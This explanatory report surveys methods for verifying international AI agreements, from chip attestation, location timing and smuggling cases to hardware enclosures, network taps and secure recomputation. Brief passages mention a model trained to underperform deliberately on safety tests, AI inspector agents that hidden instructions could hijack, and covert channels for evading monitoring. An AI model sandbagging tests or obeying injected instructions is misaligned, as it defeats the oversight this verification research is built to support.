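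Banks already use small devices that erase their keys when someone drills into the casing. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat and needs fast connections to other chips. The workshop's organisers doubt that attestation from inside a data centre would be enough against a hostile state, and suggest adding measurements from outside, such as power readings.

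### What public logs have caught

Web certificates are the digital seal with the longest record of everyday use. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks a certificate that links the site's key to its domain name, such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates. Any authority can sign for almost any site, so one careless or corrupt authority can endanger users across the web. In 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on users in Iran.

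Google launched Certificate Transparency in 2013 to make false certificates visible. Certificate authorities submit each certificate to public append-only logs, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of submission.

In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. An authority owned by Symantec, then one of the largest companies in the certificate business, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec then counted more than 2,600. An independent researcher found further violations in 2017, and Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether in 2018.

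This is stronger evidence than most seizure figures because an outsider proved that an operator's own account was incomplete. Symantec had missed or left out more than 99 per cent of the certificates, and Google used the logs to show this without access to the company's files.

But a log helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet service run by the security company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025, when other people pointed them out. The company admitted that its alerts had failed, partly because they did not properly cover certificates for numerical addresses. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

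An AI company could log the hash of every model version it serves in the same way. Evaluators would then see when a new version appeared and could ask whether anyone had tested it. Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers refuse unlogged certificates, and a log of models would need similar enforcement. For example, customers' software could reject any server whose attested model is not in the log. Apple's phones already apply this kind of check to server software.

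### Signed model files

A company that publishes its weights has the easier problem of showing people who download the model that nobody has altered the files on the way. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, with contributors from Google and Nvidia.

The tool hashes every file in the model and signs a list of the hashes. A user's computer hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list. The publisher can sign with a long-term key or use Sigstore, a free service. Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity, issues a certificate valid for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. Because the certificate expires so quickly, a thief could use a stolen key only briefly. The publisher can also check the log for models that someone else has signed in its name.

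Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025. Users can check the signature to confirm who published the files and that they are unchanged since signing, but a valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. Customers also can't check a signature on weights that stay on the company's servers. A trusted environment would have to check it before loading the weights and include the result in its attestation.

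### Finding exported chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know whether chips sold elsewhere have stayed there. A chip can give evidence of its location by answering a message quickly. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets a signed answer one millisecond later. The signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer.

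A cheat can delay a chip's answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts a chip's private key could fake the chip's location, for example by giving the key to a computer in Singapore that answers on the chip's behalf.

Delays in real networks make the location estimate rough. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China, but might not be enough to distinguish it from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

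On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented the requirement as a measure against smuggling. The software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the software also uses communication delays to assess where chips are.

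Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions in use. The company also plans to inspect customers' sites, but it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a starting date either.

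TecnoAndroid also reports that the software works with Nvidia's last three generations of chips but includes attestation only for the newer two. The oldest of the three, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200, both of which smugglers have sent to China. For these chips, Nvidia has to rely more on readings from servers that the customer controls.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that may soon become US law, would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported AI chips or checking inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether this can be done. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately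 that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill had not yet become law, but it probably would, because Congress passes a defence act every year.

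The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that companies can't prepare for them. Prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers used the time before an inspection to prepare for it.

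### Dummy servers for the inspectors

The replica-server case is the best-documented example of someone deceiving inspectors of AI hardware. According to the Department of Justice, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly diverted $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

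There were allegedly thousands of replicas, and some of those set out for the manufacturer's August 2025 audit reappeared at the later government inspection. The department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say how the inspection ended.

One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accused him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a co-founder of the manufacturer pleaded not guilty, with a trial set for November 2026, and that the third defendant was a fugitive. The charges against those two remain allegations.

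In a separate case, a Houston-area man pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. He didn't need dummies because, according to prosecutors, false shipping papers described such cargo as adapter modules and ordinary servers (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025).

An inspector who relies on signed answers to expose dummies has to make sure each answer comes from the machine in front of him. A genuine server in China could answer for a dummy over the internet, so he should disconnect the machine from outside networks or set a very short deadline for each answer.

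### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose building these protections into the hardware of AI chips. Their design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chips passes through this processor, which can check it, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

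Guarantee processors in different machines could each count the operations their own chip contributed to a training run. By combining these counts, they could sign a statement that the run used fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. They could also confirm a chip's rough location, or encrypt weights so that only approved chips could run them.

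The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as check them. It might halt a very large training run that lacked a current licence. It could also stop the chip from working if the owner failed to install an update about every three months. This power would worry any country whose rivals might control the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree on who sets the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states voting together.

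If someone broke into the enclosure, a circuit would erase the chip's keys and could also disable the chip permanently by burning out tiny fuses. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. The enclosure would have to withstand attack by a state with years to practise on its own copies, and existing confidential computing has failed much easier tests. Every side would also have to trust the factories, so Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public and open to inspection.

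A rule that depends on testing a model would still be only as good as the test. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might deliberately train a model to do badly on it, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

The guarantees would cover only chips with the enclosure, and millions of chips already in use don't have one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the enclosure in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An inspector would still have to find those chips before the enclosure could be fitted.

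## What design studies and expert interviews conclude

Power sensors, proofs, attestation and sealed enclosures each cover only part of what an inspector needs to know. Several groups have proposed ways to combine them into a system that rival states could use. Nobody has built such a system, so the proposals are based on published research, interviews with experts and the designers' engineering judgement.

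Baker and colleagues asked their 18 interviewees, from fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrow technical questions. The interviews tested the researchers' ideas, so they don't show that the 18 specialists endorse the result. Harack and 26 colleagues warn that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim in their report. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* after reviewing earlier work and talking to experts. Naci Cankaya, also at MIRI, presents *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* as his current best idea, and states his views firmly so that specialists will correct them.

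The four groups overlap, so agreement between their studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher and one of Baker's co-authors also contributed to Harack's report, and Cankaya thanks both Scher and Baker for comments.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues want to oversee work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They group the possible checks into six layers and argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

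| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Attackers can probably break today's features |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables compare traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors and recomputation | Readings such as power draw test whether the declared work explains the chips' activity | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
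| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The benefit of having six layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all six work independently, a violation escapes detection about 1.6 per cent of the time. But the last three layers depend heavily on people revealing a secret. If those three always succeed or fail together, that rises to about 6 per cent.

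The layers can also strengthen one another. A state that wanted to sabotage a chip's security features would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker's team that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because such a change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

### A shared data centre and a list of building blocks

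The Oxford scheme has two main parts. Operators would install simple, dedicated monitoring hardware in their data centres. The states would set up a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests on secret data without revealing it.

Harack and colleagues designed the scheme for difficult conditions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

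Design studies and expert interviews conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, much as they do in other international institutions. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they only might be able to verify a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies.

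Scher and Thiergart catalogue building blocks instead of proposing a single scheme. They roughly rate the feasibility of each and estimate how long it would take to develop. They rate all of the following as highly feasible.

| Building block | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, with owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | Less than 1 year |
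| Satellite images | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Less than 2 years |
| Chips that reveal their location through timed replies | 2–4 years |
| Chips with tamper-evident packaging | 1–5 years |

A high rating means states could put the measure in place, but the measure might still catch few cheats. For example, Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

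### One request through Cankaya's design

Cankaya gives the most detailed account of how the parts would fit together. His design uses network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. He assumes that a group of servers can communicate with the outside world only through tapped cables, and that guards, cameras and sensors watch for any other route.

Suppose a customer sends a question to one of these servers. Cankaya traces what happens next:

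1. The question arrives and the answer leaves on the same cable. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without knowing which packets belong to the question.
2. The hashes go to both the operator and the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a list showing which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the choice into an isolated room at the data centre, over a link that carries data in one direction only.
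4. The operator supplies the matching traffic, along with the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the exact weights and the type of chip.
5. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, piece the question and answer back together, and run the model again.
6. They screen the job. They might check whether it was inference or training, whether the model was an approved one, and whether the customer used it for something forbidden.
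7. If the computers agree, they release a short result. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the list of hashes they checked.

The inspector never sees the question, the answer or the weights. An operator who can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate.

Step 6 is the most ambitious because deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud takes judgement, while comparing a model with an approved list gives a clear answer. Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" to do much of this work. They would have to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read, which he lists as an open problem.

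The design is closer to practical for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained group, so a tap at the group's edge captures the questions and answers. A large training run links many such groups, so the inspector would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster cables inside it. Engineers are still finding out whether they can reliably split the light on those cables.

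Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, the limit would be $1 billion, or ideally $100 million. He expects operators and governments to insist on these targets. His cost estimate assumes that the tapped cables carry at most about 100 times as much data as the customers' questions and answers, and he acknowledges that researchers still need to measure what that traffic contains.

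### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

A tap handles the operator's secrets and produces the hashes the inspector relies on, so both need to trust it. The same problem with information barriers for warheads leads to a dispute over who builds the device. Cankaya avoids this dispute by having the inspector supply the tap and letting the operator check everything it sends.

An optical splitter, which is essentially two strands of glass fused together, copies the tap's output. One copy goes to the operator, who calculates the same hashes from his own record of the traffic. If the tap has added anything, the two sets of hashes don't match.

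A compromised tap could still send the correct hashes while hiding a message in their timing or in tiny variations in the light. The operator therefore passes the signal through his own equipment, which converts it to electricity and back into light, and can send it on in batches at random times. Because this equipment could also alter the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the tap, which compares it with what it sent.

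The isolated room contains at least three sets of computers, one belonging to each side and one to a third party. They all receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. A rigged machine belonging to the operator therefore can't approve a false record alone, and the inspector can't use a rigged machine to send out a secret without the other machines detecting it.

Both sides need to examine only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, which contain no software. They can look at a splitter under a microscope, or remove one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

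Each side still needs a computer that it trusts, but that computer can be very simple. It gives the heavy calculation to an ordinary AI chip and compares the result with the operator's claim. The AI chip doesn't receive the claim, so it can't just repeat it. This precaution would fail if someone had rigged the chip and the operator had hidden the expected answer in the chip's inputs.

### Existing chips, years of work and physical access

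The studies differ on how much new technology an agreement would need.

| Study | Existing AI chips | Time | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Can stay, with separate devices attached | Whistleblower programmes soon; technical layers after much more research | Both sides guard and inspect the devices |
| Harack and colleagues | Enough for some agreements | A few years for rules on data centres | Both sides check a joint data centre |
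| Scher and Thiergart | Can stay, with inspections or added enclosures | From less than 1 year to about 5 | Can often replace technology |
| Cankaya | Can stay | Weeks or months to deploy | Essential, alongside recomputation |

None of the studies would require states to replace every chip before verification starts. They disagree about whether future chips should report on themselves. Baker and colleagues think such reports could eventually be the most precise evidence, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. A hardware security expert told the team that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they could obtain. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

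Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up trying to build an advanced chip that two rivals can both trust. He points out that nuclear researchers spent three decades on the problem and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, and would start with a separate monitoring processor and a sealed enclosure, then move the same functions onto AI chips within perhaps three to five years. Successful attacks on existing trusted execution environments support Cankaya's caution, at least for agreements between major powers.

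Baker and colleagues are also more doubtful than Cankaya about taps at the edge of a group of servers. They want the strongest taps to read everything that passes between AI chips, and think taps further away may be useful only as a supplement to recomputation. Cankaya accepts taps at the edge because his design recomputes the work behind the traffic in an isolated room. The operator could still run hidden work inside the group, but would need a secret way to get the results out, such as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line.

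Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below about a kilobit a second than to stop them completely. At that speed, moving the trillion-weight model would take about 500 years, so the operator could not extract a secretly trained model or combine several groups for ordinary training. But a leak that slow could still carry about 60 tokens of text a second, enough for a few secret users. The dispute over taps therefore matters most if an agreement has to prevent small-scale use of a dangerous model.

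The time estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Cankaya sets weeks or months as a requirement for equipment made from existing components, but parts of his design still need development and testing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a sealed enclosure with a monitoring processor would take one to two years to develop and about another year to mass-produce and fit. Harack's five-year estimate depends on governments making a serious effort, which they have not yet done.

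Scher and Thiergart make the strongest case for physical access. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and limit how fast data can leave each group. Cameras and visits would confirm that nobody had added a cable. A limit of 10 megabits a second would let each group send about 600,000 tokens of text a second. In ordinary training, however, the groups would have to exchange an update for every weight repeatedly, and at that speed one exchange for a trillion-weight model would take more than 18 days.

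This method would require no access to the operator's code and no new AI chips. But it would become less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication, and a limit this strict could block services that produce images or video. MIRI also hopes for chips that can run models but not train them. The market for specialised inference chips has grown since the original report, but a determined state might still be able to train models on them.

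Physical access can replace much of the technology needed to verify rules about where chips are or how they are connected, but it helps much less with rules about which model they run.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Taps and cameras are useful only at sites the inspector knows about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten ways of detecting unauthorised training and data centres by what they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and others need rules about advanced hardware.

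Satellites can show the construction of a large building and its power supply, but only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to contain AI chips. A state could also put its chips underground or under water. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. If developers can train a model across many small sites, inspectors would have to find sites much smaller than that.

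They therefore recommend tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. The millions already in use are harder to trace. States would have to combine declarations, inspections and intelligence. The smuggling cases show that sales records can be wrong.

Baker and colleagues would also check random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. As a further safeguard, they discuss tamper-resistant servers that block forbidden work, so that a hidden data centre would be of little use. Neither measure would cover chips that a state made in a secret factory.

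People might report violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without including everyone who built or maintained the data centres. If 300 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent. With 20 carefully chosen people who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance drops to about 2 per cent.

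These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely if they all fear the same punishment. A state could also keep a secret project small, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Baker's team suggests regular private meetings between inspectors and staff to make it harder for a government to silence them. The programme would still depend on the government allowing those meetings.

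Intelligence agencies don't need such permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weaker agencies would have to rely on stronger ones, which may have their own reasons to make an accusation or keep quiet.

### Faults that look like cheating

A mismatch in the records could come from a fault or from cheating. If an inspector checks 10,000 records a month and faults affect one record in 5,000, an honest operator will have two mismatches a month on average. An operator who also falsifies one record in 10,000 will average three. A month with three or more mismatches is weak evidence of cheating, because an honest operator would have such a month about a third of the time.

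A longer record makes it easier to tell the honest operator from the cheat. Over a year, the honest operator averages 24 mismatches and the cheat averages 36, a total the honest operator would reach in only about 1 per cent of years. But by the end of that year, the cheat might have finished training a forbidden model.

A lower fault rate would help more than a longer wait. Cankaya argues that operators can make recomputation match the original output exactly if they record details such as the software version and the number of requests the chips processed together. If this works across the many systems companies use, an operator could no longer blame rounding for a mismatch.

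Even if both sides know that someone cheated, they may not know who. A customer might have broken the rules without telling the cloud company, or a company might have done so without telling its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations. Both are closer to the chips than a foreign inspector, so if they fail to report a violation, they may have been involved. That presumption is reasonable for a large training run, but it could make a careless government look guilty.

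Under the proposed series of escalating responses, an inspector would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand closer checks or a temporary shutdown. Partial penalties are another option. Cankaya wants the procedure to end with a clear finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves the details to negotiators. Some cases may never produce a clear finding, so an agreement should state what happens when the evidence remains unclear.

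### When better checks reveal more secrets

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, an inspector might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could show how quickly a country can gather computing power for a crisis.

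Even a summary can reveal a lot. If an operator reports only the share of its chips used for training each month, and that share jumps from 20 to 80 per cent, a rival learns roughly when a major project began. By combining this with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases, the rival may be able to guess when the new model will be ready. Better AI analysis helps the inspector detect cheating, but it also makes such guesses more accurate.

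Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears these guesses will share less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the state's original fear. He compares this with the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear test inspections a year.

Designers respond that a system can limit what information leaves the building. In Cankaya's design, the inspector stores hashes instead of data, so even a better AI model in ten years would have nothing to analyse. The operator also sees every message sent to the inspector. Scher and Thiergart note that timing a chip's replies can reveal its general location without anyone entering the building.

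This is a good answer to the fear that inspectors will take the weights, but it doesn't cover everything Daley describes. The number of hashes might show how busy a site was, unless the operator added dummy traffic. A rigged machine in the isolated room could also deliberately cause a fault to signal "yes" or "no". That one bit wouldn't help a rival copy a model, but it could reveal whether a site does military work. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate, and he accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter.

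Daley thinks states can slow the loop but not stop it. He recommends testing what each method reveals when an inspector uses it repeatedly and combines the results with other sources. He also wants experts from both sides to test the equipment together before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists did this for the later nuclear test ban treaty, but it took two decades.

He also warns that it may be too late to act if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the operator has trained and copied the model. Cankaya's inspectors could recheck old records with better software to catch tricks they had missed. They would also have to sample recent records regularly to give any warning.

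### What the United States and China might accept

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the US and China could develop methods that both trust.

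The paper does not claim to have found an arrangement that both governments would accept. According to the paper, finding one will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and companies. The paper is evidence that researchers from both countries can agree on a common framework, but not that either government has accepted inspections.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* expects talks between the two governments to take at least one to two years. It predicts flexible arrangements, such as contacts between technical experts with political oversight, rather than a single arms-control treaty. One obstacle is that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. American inspectors might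 therefore not know whose declaration to check.

Anthropic's promised prototype for signing outputs and Nvidia's new tracking requirement show that some demand for checks already exists without a treaty. Governments have also introduced rules that require AI developers to report on their own systems. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, warns that such reports don't replace outside checks.

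Developers of verification tools still need to know which claims to check. Amodo, which develops verification equipment, has asked governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. Its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims an operator might have to support, such as that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.
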